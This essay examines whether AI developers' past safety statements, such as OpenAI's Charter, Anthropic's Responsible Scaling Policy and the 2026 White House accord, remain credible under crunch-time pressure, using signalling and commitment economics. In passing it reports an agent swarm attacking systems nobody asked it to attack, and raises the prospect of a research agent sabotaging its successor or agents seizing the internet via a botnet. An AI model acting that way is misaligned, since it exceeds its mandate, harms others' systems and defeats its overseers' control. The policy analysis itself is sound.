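# Whether AI developers' past safety statements hold them to account in a crunch period

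## What AI developers have promised, and what a crunch period is

A handful of companies, usually called developers or labs in writing on AI policy, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Leaders of several of these companies have warned that their technology could end in catastrophe. They have also explained many times why the public should let them build it anyway, largely by saying what they will do when the danger becomes real. They say they will test their models, let outsiders check the tests, hold back a model that looks too dangerous, and stop altogether if they have to.

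Developers made many of these statements in years when keeping them required little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have gained little from extra time to study them. By September 2026 he thought that developers had to slow down. The older statements now apply in conditions that developers had not yet faced when they made them, which people who think about AI risk call crunch time, or a crunch period.

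### What makes a crunch period

The term "crunch time" has no settled meaning. *Slowing AI*, a short forum post, defines it as the period "shortly before critical models are deployed". *What's going on with crunch time*, another forum post, defines it as a period when the important decisions affecting how advanced AI turns out are concentrated. Such a period could last a day or five years, so the second definition is too loose for judging whether somebody kept their word.

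A crunch period, defined more tightly, is a stretch of weeks or months with four features: a developer has models at or near a dangerous capability, it must decide within weeks what to do about them, its rivals are close behind, and people outside the company can see little of what is happening.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Amodei gave another example in September 2026, when he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was extrapolating from an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That swarm did little damage, but he argued that a more capable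 one that behaved as badly could do a great deal.

The AI Futures blog stresses the shortage of time above all. It says the leading American company might have "just weeks to decide" whether to hand its computing power to an AI research agent that it does not understand. An agent with bad goals might sabotage the development of its own successor. But if the company holds back a sound agent, it loses the safety research the agent could have done, and perhaps the American lead over China as well. A promise to pause is therefore unlikely to settle the question, because a developer that wants to break it will usually have a respectable argument for doing so.

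Close rivals add to the pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

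Outsiders mainly see the models that companies release. A developer may gain more from keeping its strongest model for its own research than from selling it, so the AI Futures contributors expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a journalist's report based on more than two dozen sources, made public the fears of staff at both companies about what their employers had built but not yet released.

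By this definition, autumn 2026 looks much like a crunch period. The deadline is the doubtful feature, because only the companies know which decisions they face and when. More generally, outsiders can't count on an announcement that a crunch period has begun. *What's going on with crunch time* raises the possibility that a single lab might know the moment had come while nobody else did. It also considers that crunch time might never come, because the important decisions are scattered in clusters over time or have already been made.

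### Five kinds of statement

Developers' statements about safety fall roughly into five kinds: statements of values, forecasts of their own conduct, if-then commitments in safety frameworks, pledges to governments, and claims about who can overrule the chief executive. These kinds overlap, and some documents contain several.

OpenAI's Charter is the standard example of a statement of values. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported on it on 10 April 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of the text is too general for anyone to break, but one clause is more specific. OpenAI wrote that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project",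 and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The clause was still on the company's website in June 2026. OpenAI has changed other statements of its values. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

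A forecast is a developer's prediction of its own behaviour. In May 2023 a US senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he would pause development for six months or longer. Altman rejected a pause set by the calendar and said that audits and safety standards mattered more (quoted in AI Impacts 2023). But he expected that there would be times when OpenAI found something it did not understand and "we really do need to take a pause". He did not say how long such a pause would last or who would decide on it. Amodei made a similar forecast in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He added that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That forecast depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders have no way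 to inspect.

If-then commitments are more exact. They say that if a model reaches a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues. Developers make these commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do about them. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to the AI Futures blog, the company began with the routes to catastrophe it worried about most. These were misuse of a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. It then set out which test results would signal higher risk and which precautions would follow.

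Anthropic did not try to write rules for every future model. It undertook to define a second level of thresholds and precautions by the time a model crossed the first, then a third before crossing the second, so that a plan would always exist for the next step. If it could not meet the requirements of the next level, it would not train or deploy a model that needed them. (It withdrew that last promise in February 2026.)

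Other developers followed with broadly similar frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, which vary in rigour and detail. Some thresholds are numerical. xAI's August 2025 framework, for instance, barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Other thresholds leave much more to judgement. In both cases the developer sets the threshold, measures its own model against it and decides what the result requires.

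Companies often repeat to governments what they have already said in their own documents. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and adhere to them. They had made looser commitments to the White House the year before. The latest such pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control over their most capable models: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

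The last kind of statement is the claim that somebody can overrule the person in charge. In June 2023 Altman said at a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that he thought this was important. Such a claim describes a power that exists now, and it is reassuring only if the people who hold that power would be willing and able to use it. According to the AI Futures blog, this matters in a crunch period because, as AGI comes closer and the company's valuation soars, its chief executive and shareholders have a strong financial interest in not pausing, so someone whose incentive is to reduce risk needs influence over the decision.

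Claims about control can also go out of date when a company changes its legal form. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was a non-profit so that it could "stay accountable to humanity as a whole", and compares this with Altman's later remark to shareholders that the company was considering becoming a for-profit corporation. When the restructuring went through in 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the state had won concessions and predicted that "safety will be prioritized", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. A state official's prediction about a company is weaker than a commitment by the company itself.

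### Was it a promise, was it believable, and can anyone enforce it?

Arguments about whether developers keep their word tend to conflate inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises. ControlAI's list, for example, puts all three under one heading. One entry contrasts Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with a later remark that his worst fear was the effect on industry. He may have changed his mind or been insincere on one of the two occasions, but he had not promised to keep the same view. Another entry contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with its release of a model that it advertised as outperforming competitors. If Anthropic did make that commitment, the entry describes a broken promise, which calls for different evidence than the Altman case.

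A statement is a promise if the speaker takes on an obligation about their own conduct, in terms that let others judge later whether they met it. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked developers' safety practices, urged companies to explain their plans for various situations but to keep these explanations distinct from binding commitments. Altman's remark to the Senate counts as an explanation. The project also recommended conditional commitments for steps that would set a company back and do no good if it took them alone. The developer commits to act if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and explains what would count as assurance. Such a commitment is a promise even if the condition is never met.

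Whether a promise is believable depends on the speaker's motives and on what they would give up by keeping it. On 12 September 2026, within nine hours of one another, the heads of four leading developers endorsed slowing development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the reply of David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. Sacks doubted that the executives meant what they said, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down at once, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. He also objected to the policy itself, because he thought a slowdown would let adversaries with no such qualms catch up.

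The companies made a public commitment in the September accord, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so it gives no agency a new power to punish a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

A promise can be worth something even if no one can enforce it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, regardless of what its rivals did. By Amodei's account they had started work by November, though no law required the company to let them in. But a developer can make a promise sincerely and still not keep it. In 2025 the AI Futures contributors judged that Anthropic took its safety framework relatively seriously, but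 noted that it had already backed away from one of its original commitments when that became inconvenient.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- February 2023: OpenAI calls for independent audits before the release of new systems, in "Planning for AGI and beyond".
- May 2023: Altman testifies before the US Senate.
- July 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others make voluntary commitments to the White House.
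- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns as chief executive within days.
- May 2024: Developers make their safety pledges at the AI Seoul Summit.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- August 2025: xAI publishes its full safety framework.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.
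- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- February 2026: Anthropic releases version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without the earlier promise to pause.
- July 2026: Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorse its direction the same day.
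- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 2026: Amodei proposes five principles for AI legislation and reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic.
- 24 November 2026: Mills reports the fears of Anthropic and OpenAI employees about unreleased models.

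## What a statement can reveal about the developer that makes it

Suppose two developers publish the same statement, "If our next model looks too dangerous, we will stop." The careful developer would stop, even at great expense, while the careless one would find a reason to carry on. Outsiders can't see inside either company, so they can't tell from the statement alone which developer is careful.

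A developer knows what kind of company it is, but outsiders have to infer that from what it says and does. Economists call this a signalling problem, and they call the kind of company the developer's "type". Sorting developers into two types is a simplification, since most companies employ people of both kinds, but it is enough to show why outsiders learn so little from most safety statements.

The problem also hurts careful developers, because they get no credit for their care. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that without compelling evidence that AI work is benign, "distrust and corner-cutting will predominate".

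### How far a statement should move an outsider

Suppose there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, so an outsider who picks one at random has a 50% chance of picking a careful one. If all the careful developers make a certain safety statement, how much the outsider learns from hearing it depends on how many careless developers also make it.

If 100 careful developers and 90 careless ones make the same statement, 100 of the 190 are careful. An outsider's trust that any one of them is careful should then rise only from 50% to 53%, so the outsider learns little from the statement. If only 20 careless developers make it, 100 of the 120 are careful, and trust should rise to 83%.

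This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If *p* is the outsider's starting trust and *q* is the share of careless developers that make the statement, trust after the statement is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). An outsider who starts at 20% instead of 50% ends at 22% when *q* is 90%, and at 56% when *q* is 20%.

Making more undemanding pledges adds little reason to trust a developer. Ten statements, each of which 90% of careless developers would make, could together raise trust from 50% to 74%, but only if careless developers decided on each one independently. A company willing to sign one such pledge will probably sign the other nine, in which case all ten provide about as much evidence as one.

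A promise can be a reason to think a developer is less careful, because some careful developers may refuse to promise what they aren't sure they can deliver. If 80% of careful developers make a promise and 90% of careless ones do, a reader who was 50% confident that a developer is careful should lower that to 47% after hearing the promise.

All the major American developers signed the Seoul pledges of 2024, so signing isn't evidence that any one of them is more careful than the others. The pledges may still be useful as obligations.

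### When free statements still carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when, using the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and Rayco, a company that doesn't. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco what she can do and Rayco believes her.

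Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance. Sally will want that job whatever her ability, so she will say her ability is high even if it isn't, and Rayco will learn nothing from her claim.

A promise to pause looks much more like the case with the better-paid job. Every developer wants regulators and the public to think it is careful, and careless developers need that reputation at least as much as careful ones. Warnings about particular dangers can be closer to the case where Sally has no reason to lie. If a developer finds that its model can attack hospital computers, it may well want the government to know exactly how bad the problem is, because both lose if an attack succeeds.

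Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled what happens when a speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Suppose carefulness runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each developer wants outsiders to rate it 0.1 higher than it deserves. Exact claims would not be credible, because a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.6, outsiders would learn to discount the claim, and the developer would then claim more.

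Outsiders can still believe two vague claims, though. Developers below 0.3 say they are "fairly careful", and those above 0.3 say they are "very careful". Outsiders rate each group at its average, which is 0.15 for the first and 0.65 for the second. A developer at 0.2 would like a rating of 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, it truthfully says "fairly careful". But if developers want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, outsiders learn nothing even from these two claims. That is discouraging for a crunch period, when a developer that wants to press on with a risky model gains a lot by looking safer than it is.

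A safety statement from a named executive probably deserves slightly more weight than game theory alone would give it. Farrell and Rabin show that ignoring everything a speaker says is always a consistent way to behave, but they think it absurd as a description of people who share a language. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

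Many developers' statements require very little of them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's claim to be "working to ensure AI benefits everyone", alongside the worry in OpenAI's Charter about a race that leaves no time for precautions. Careless developers could publish either sentence without changing anything they do. More detailed commitments can be almost as undemanding, because developers judge their own compliance and, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, revise the text when they like. A careless developer therefore gives up little by making a promise it expects to rewrite.

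### Why the cost has to differ

Spence (1973) argued in *Job Market Signaling* that when all applicants say they are able, employers can use education to tell the more able from the less able. This works even if the education teaches nothing useful for the job, provided that less able people need more time, money or effort to get it.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anybody with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everybody else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage by 1. Less productive workers won't meet it if *y*\* is more than 1. More productive workers will if *y*\*/2 is less than 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly.

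The same reasoning gives a test for developers. A signal sorts the careful from the careless if

*cost to a careful developer ≤ benefit of winning trust ≤ cost to a careless developer.*

Suppose, with invented figures, that trust is worth $10 billion to a developer. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company costs a careful developer $4 billion in delay and effort. It costs a careless one $12 billion, because the evaluators will find problems it has to fix or explain, so only the careful developer lets them in. A blog post about responsibility costs both of them almost nothing, so both publish one. A year without any new models might cost each of them $30 billion, in which case neither offers it.

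Spence's reasoning implies that if a signal is an equal burden for careful and careless developers, both will make the same choice and observers won't learn which is which. This matters for AI because people often treat any sacrifice of revenue as proof of good faith. Losing a billion dollars of sales is about as unpleasant for a careless developer as for a careful one. The loss distinguishes them only if the careful developer gets something in return that the careless one doesn't value, such as a lower chance of hurting people. A large sacrifice may also mostly show that a company is rich, since a rich company can afford gestures that would ruin a poor one.

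Spence also noted that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and not another. For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of the 2023 pledges, quotes a promise to guard against insider threats with the same care that companies take over their most valuable intellectual property. A developer has commercial reasons to do that anyway, so keeping the promise shows that it looks after its property but is little evidence of whether it would pause.

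*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory, in which the meaning of a signal depends on who sends it and what they then do. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers convey that their technology and methods are good for society. An ethical declaration conveys this only if it accompanies ethical behaviour reliably enough for others to learn the connection. Even if its drafters are sincere, the declaration may be useless as evidence of how the company will behave.

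Rosenstock suggests looking for signals that are hard to fake. Some gazelles jump high in front of a predator, which a slow gazelle can't do convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can grow the same colours. On this view, difficulty and expense both keep impostors out. Most ethics statements are easy to copy, like the frogs' colours. An independent audit is harder to fake, more like the gazelle's jump, at least if the auditor can choose what to look at.

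However, Rosenstock warns that signals requiring large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success, in which case even careful developers can't send them.

### Costs paid now and costs paid on breach

The best-known classification of costly signals comes from the study of war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it mobilises its army, because it has spent the money whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it issues a public threat. It loses nothing if it follows through, but its own public may punish it for backing down, which Fearon called an audience cost.

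In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to work in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the distinction combines two questions: when the sender bears the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating them gives four kinds of cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the same four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table lists the four kinds with examples from AI, some from the brief.

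| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of keeping its word | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | None: the money is gone either way | Building test facilities; revenue already lost by holding back a model |
| Installment | Later, over time | None: the bills arrive either way | Continuing outside verification; room and access for embedded evaluators |
| Reducible | At the time of the signal | The developer recovers some of the cost | Research into models whose workings people can interpret |
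| Tied hands | Later | The developer avoids the cost | Public promises to test models or to pause |

Reducible costs deserve more attention than they get in arguments about developers. A company that means to build safe models will use its interpretability research and so recover part of what it spent, while a company that intends to ignore the results will recover nothing. The net cost is therefore higher for the careless developer, as Spence's condition requires.

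The clearest examples of costs paid early are models that developers held back. Amodei said on a podcast, as NDTV reported in February 2026, that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and kept it back for fear of starting an arms race. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he added that the decision cost the company the lead in consumer AI. The CSET brief had already used this delay as a case study. It classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and judged that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. It was less impressed by the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks, because the hurried competition that followed ChatGPT had overshadowed it. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

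The Claude case is decent evidence, but Amodei himself estimated the size of the loss. He did so years later, when the story made his company look good, and nobody knows how well Claude would have sold if it had been released early.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes two more cases. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and released it in stages over the year. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find security holes in every major operating system, to a programme for around forty companies. Anthropic had far more to lose in 2026 than OpenAI did in 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product and the GPT-2 delay can't have cost it much in sales.

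Individuals can also send costly signals. Dubach, a blogger, calls Amodei's refusal to become OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 the most expensive signal he could have sent. The example is weaker than that suggests, because Amodei already ran his own fast-growing company, and an ambitious person with no interest in safety might have refused too.

Tied hands raise a different problem, because the developer pays the cost only if somebody notices the breach and acts on it. Suppose the invented developer for which trust is worth $10 billion would lose $40 billion in customers and staff if it were caught breaking a promise, but outsiders have only a 10% chance of finding out. The expected penalty is $4 billion, so a careless developer gains by promising and then breaking its word. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty rises to $20 billion and the developer can no longer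 profit from a false promise.

A developer might make a safety promise and keep it out of fear. The promise has then changed the developer's behaviour without revealing its character, and for most people that is good enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar distinction in discussing how the United States could reassure rival countries that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One way to make a commitment credible is to convey what you want, and another is to change your own incentives so that what you want matters less.

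Quek ran experiments in 2017 to test how large a cost it takes to make a threat more believable. In them, 1,707 American adults read about a fictional country threatening war over territory. Quek varied the type of cost attached to the threat and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 for no cost, 2.99 for a small cost and 4.27 for a large one. With tied hands, the averages were 4.45, 4.18 and 4.91. The dips at the small cost could be chance, but small costs of these two types clearly did not make the threat more believable. With reducible costs, the ratings rose steadily from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

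In these experiments, ordinary people judged an imaginary threat to fight, which is different from a promise to hold back. The experiments also measured what people believed, not what they should have believed. Still, the pattern fits the theory fairly well. If a developer makes a token sacrifice when it could easily have made a bigger one, outsiders have some reason to be unimpressed.

### When talking about safety pays

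All of this assumes that the reward for a safety statement is trust, and that a careless developer must give something up to earn it. Critics of the AI companies reply that safety talk is good business in its own right because it attracts staff, reassures customers and wins political favour. If so, a careless developer has good reason to make such statements too.

Spence's model can account for this objection. In a footnote, Spence observed that education may bring other returns, such as status, and that these should count towards the reward. The same applies to developers. In the example with the evaluators, the careless developer kept them out because admitting them would cost $12 billion, more than the $10 billion that trust was worth. If admitting evaluators also brings in $3 billion through better recruits and new contracts, the reward rises to $13 billion and the careless developer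 lets them in. Admitting evaluators then no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, even though it costs the same as before.

The evidence for these extra returns, in both staff and customers, is suggestive at best. Dubach notes that roughly fourteen OpenAI researchers followed Amodei when he left to found Anthropic, a company that made safety its purpose. Some presumably went for that reason, though people also follow colleagues they like working with. The evidence on customers is a vendor's opinion, not sales data. NineTwoThree, which sells AI services, writes on its blog that Anthropic's pledge to pause gave business buyers "something concrete to point to during procurement".

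On political favour, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) argues that many companies benefit from promoting a sense of crisis, and cites *The Economist* for the view that alarmism can make commercial sense for dominant firms. The institute campaigns against regulation, so it has reasons to distrust companies that ask for more, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. Rules that only large developers can afford to follow would help those developers, whether or not their executives are sincere.

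A developer can benefit commercially even from holding back a model. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also tells investors and business customers that it is very powerful. Holding back GPT-2 and Claude Mythos was both a sacrifice and an advertisement for their developers, and it's hard to tell from outside which effect was larger.

A safety statement is better evidence about a developer when the reward for making it depends on the developer's conduct. A careless developer can win customers with a safety page on its website as easily as a careful one can. But an engineer who joins because of that page will soon see how the company treats its test results. If staff would leave on finding that the page was false, using safety claims to recruit is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one, so the page is some evidence that the developer is careful.

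Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second listener can keep a speaker honest or undermine communication that would otherwise have been honest. For example, a developer may want to tell investors that it will never slow down and regulators that it will, but it would have trouble saying both in public. But a developer that would be frank with regulators about a flaw in private may play it down in public because its customers are listening.

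Rewarding a signal also makes it less informative. Rosenstock connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If governments and buyers reward companies for having a safety framework, even companies that don't intend to be bound by one will produce one. Publishing a framework probably revealed more about a developer in September 2023, when only Anthropic had done it, than it does now.

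On balance, the objection seriously weakens statements as evidence about a developer, but it weakens acts that expose the developer's conduct much less. Every developer benefits equally from talking about safety, whereas letting an evaluator see the real test results most benefits a developer whose results are good. Rosenstock therefore suggests spending less effort on extracting promises, which every company would like to make without having to keep, and more on the signals that companies give off in their ordinary work.

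Even when a signal distinguishes between types of developer, it only shows what they were like when they sent it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The standard models assume that a sender's type stays fixed, but in reality the people in charge get replaced, and those who remain may come to want different things as their power grows. Anthropic was a small company with nothing yet on sale when it held back Claude in 2022, so that decision is weaker evidence of what it would give up in 2026 than of what it would have given up then.

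## Why a promise is harder to keep when the stakes rise

A developer that sincerely promises to pause still has to decide whether to do it when the time comes. By then it has already gained whatever trust it was going to get from the promise, and it faces only the downsides of pausing.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a believable promise to pause is worth $8 billion to a developer because it wins patience from regulators, loyalty from staff and business from cautious customers. Suppose also that the pause itself later costs $6 billion. A developer that promises and then pauses ends up $2 billion better off than one that never promised. But once it has the $8 billion, it would do even better by breaking the promise and continuing its work. If outsiders expect this, they give it nothing for the promise, and the developer gains nothing. It would have been $2 billion better off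 if it had been unable to break its promise.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce now but will no longer be the best to carry out later. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that time inconsistency can lead to bad results even when a government knows exactly what its policies will do and wants only what is good for the public. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and nobody would if people were sure that it would never pay for flood protection. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees.

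The government in this example considers the whole future at every date, so it isn't short-sighted. People decide whether to build based partly on what they expect it to do about the dams, but by the time it decides, the houses are already there and it can no longer influence that choice. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments can often do better by following a rule than by choosing whatever looks best at each moment. In this example, a law against building in the flood plain would be enough.

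AI investors are in a similar position to the house builders. Investors who pay for an enormous data centre can guess that the developer won't want to leave it idle. Gallagher cites a July 2024 forecast by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would easily discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient. They argued partly that the people funding billion-dollar training runs would not put up with commitments that reduced their returns.

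A safety framework looks like the kind of rule Kydland and Prescott recommended, but the developer that wrote it can rewrite it. The developer therefore needs some other reason to stick to it.

### When keeping a promise pays

The most familiar reason to keep a promise is so that people will believe the next one. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other many times. A player who could profit by cheating today may hold back because the others would stop cooperating tomorrow. Raub (2009) points out in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, that this deterrent can fail when a player gets a "golden opportunity", a chance to cheat so attractive that the prospect of later punishment doesn't deter them.

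A good reputation is worth more the longer it will matter. If it brings in $1 billion a year, and each year there is a 90% chance that it will still matter the next year, its expected future value is $9 billion, ignoring interest. If that chance falls to 50%, the expected value falls to $1 billion.

A simple condition puts reputation and punishment together. A developer that cares only about its own payoff keeps its word if

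*G* ≤ *q*(*L* + *δR*).

Here *G* is what the developer gains by breaking the promise, *q* is the chance that others detect the breach, and *L* is the direct penalty, such as a fine or lost contracts. *R* is the future value of a good reputation, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer puts on that future value. The table applies the condition to a calm period and a crunch period, using invented figures that could represent billions of dollars.

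| | Calm period | Crunch period |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise (*G*) | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of detection (*q*) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Direct penalty (*L*) | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the future (*δ*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Future value of a good name (*R*) | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of breaking it | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Does the promise hold? | Yes | No |

The developer has the same character in both columns. In the crunch period, it gains more from carrying on because its rivals are close. Outsiders also see less of what it does, and its leaders care more about the next three months than about their reputation in five years. Even if *G* stayed at 2, the developer would break its promise, because the lower *q* and *δ* reduce the expected loss from doing so to 1.4.

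For the promise to hold in the crunch period, the direct penalty would have to rise from 1 to 12.5. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough. Even if outsiders were certain to discover a breach, the expected loss from it would rise only to 3.5, well short of the 6 needed to deter it. But certain detection would reduce the required penalty from 12.5 to 3.5.

Developers' circumstances suggest how these quantities move. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". In the condition's terms, he was describing a high *G*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's RSP, said that the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but such pressure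 would lower *q*, because a developer that declares its model below the threshold has not visibly broken its promise. As for *L*, the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is tiny beside the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI.

### The last round

Reputation gives a developer a reason to keep a promise only if it expects to need its good name later. Some people think the first company to build AI far beyond human ability will become so powerful that it no longer needs the goodwill of customers, regulators or anybody else. A developer that believes this about its next model will put *R* at zero when it decides whether to break its word, which is the decision where outsiders most need reputation to restrain it. With the other crunch figures unchanged, the expected cost of a breach drops to 0.4.

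A known final decision can undermine the promise at every earlier one. If everybody knows that there will be exactly ten decisions, the developer has no reputation to protect at the tenth, so it will break its word. Outsiders expect this and won't trust it at the tenth however well it behaves at the ninth. The developer therefore has nothing to lose by breaking its word at the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier decision. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, cites the economist Lester Telser's point that any finite sequence of dealings that relies only on future business will unravel in this way.

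The unravelling happens only if everybody can identify the last round in advance, and a developer may not believe that there is one. Its leaders may expect rivals to catch up, governments to remain stronger than any company, and courts to look back at what it did. That view is reasonable, and probably right for most of the decisions that developers face. But a promise can fail even when the developer still has a future to protect, as in the crunch column of the table.

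Another reply is that the people who run a developer may have real values. Raub's survey mentions models of people whose own norms punish them if they abuse somebody's trust. Guilt doesn't depend on getting caught, so it belongs outside the brackets:

*G* ≤ *q*(*L* + *δR*) + *V*,

where *V* is what breaking the promise would cost the decision-makers in their own eyes. In the crunch example, *V* would have to be at least 4.6. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, a Nobel lecture, holds that most people do what they say most of the time without working out whether it pays, but expects people to defect from cooperation as the stakes increase.

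An executive's values can also weigh against keeping a promise, making *V* negative. One who cares deeply about safety may conclude that breaking a promise to pause is the responsible choice, because pausing would give the lead to someone less careful.

Fear of a catastrophe that would also harm its own staff may not be enough to make a developer keep its promise. If breaking the promise adds a 5% chance of a disaster that the developer would count as a loss of 40, the gain in the crunch example falls from 6 to 4, which still exceeds 1.4. The developer keeps its word only if the added chance is 11.5% or more. Only the danger added by breaking the promise counts, so if a rival would take the same risk anyway, pausing might make the developer little safer.

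### What race models find

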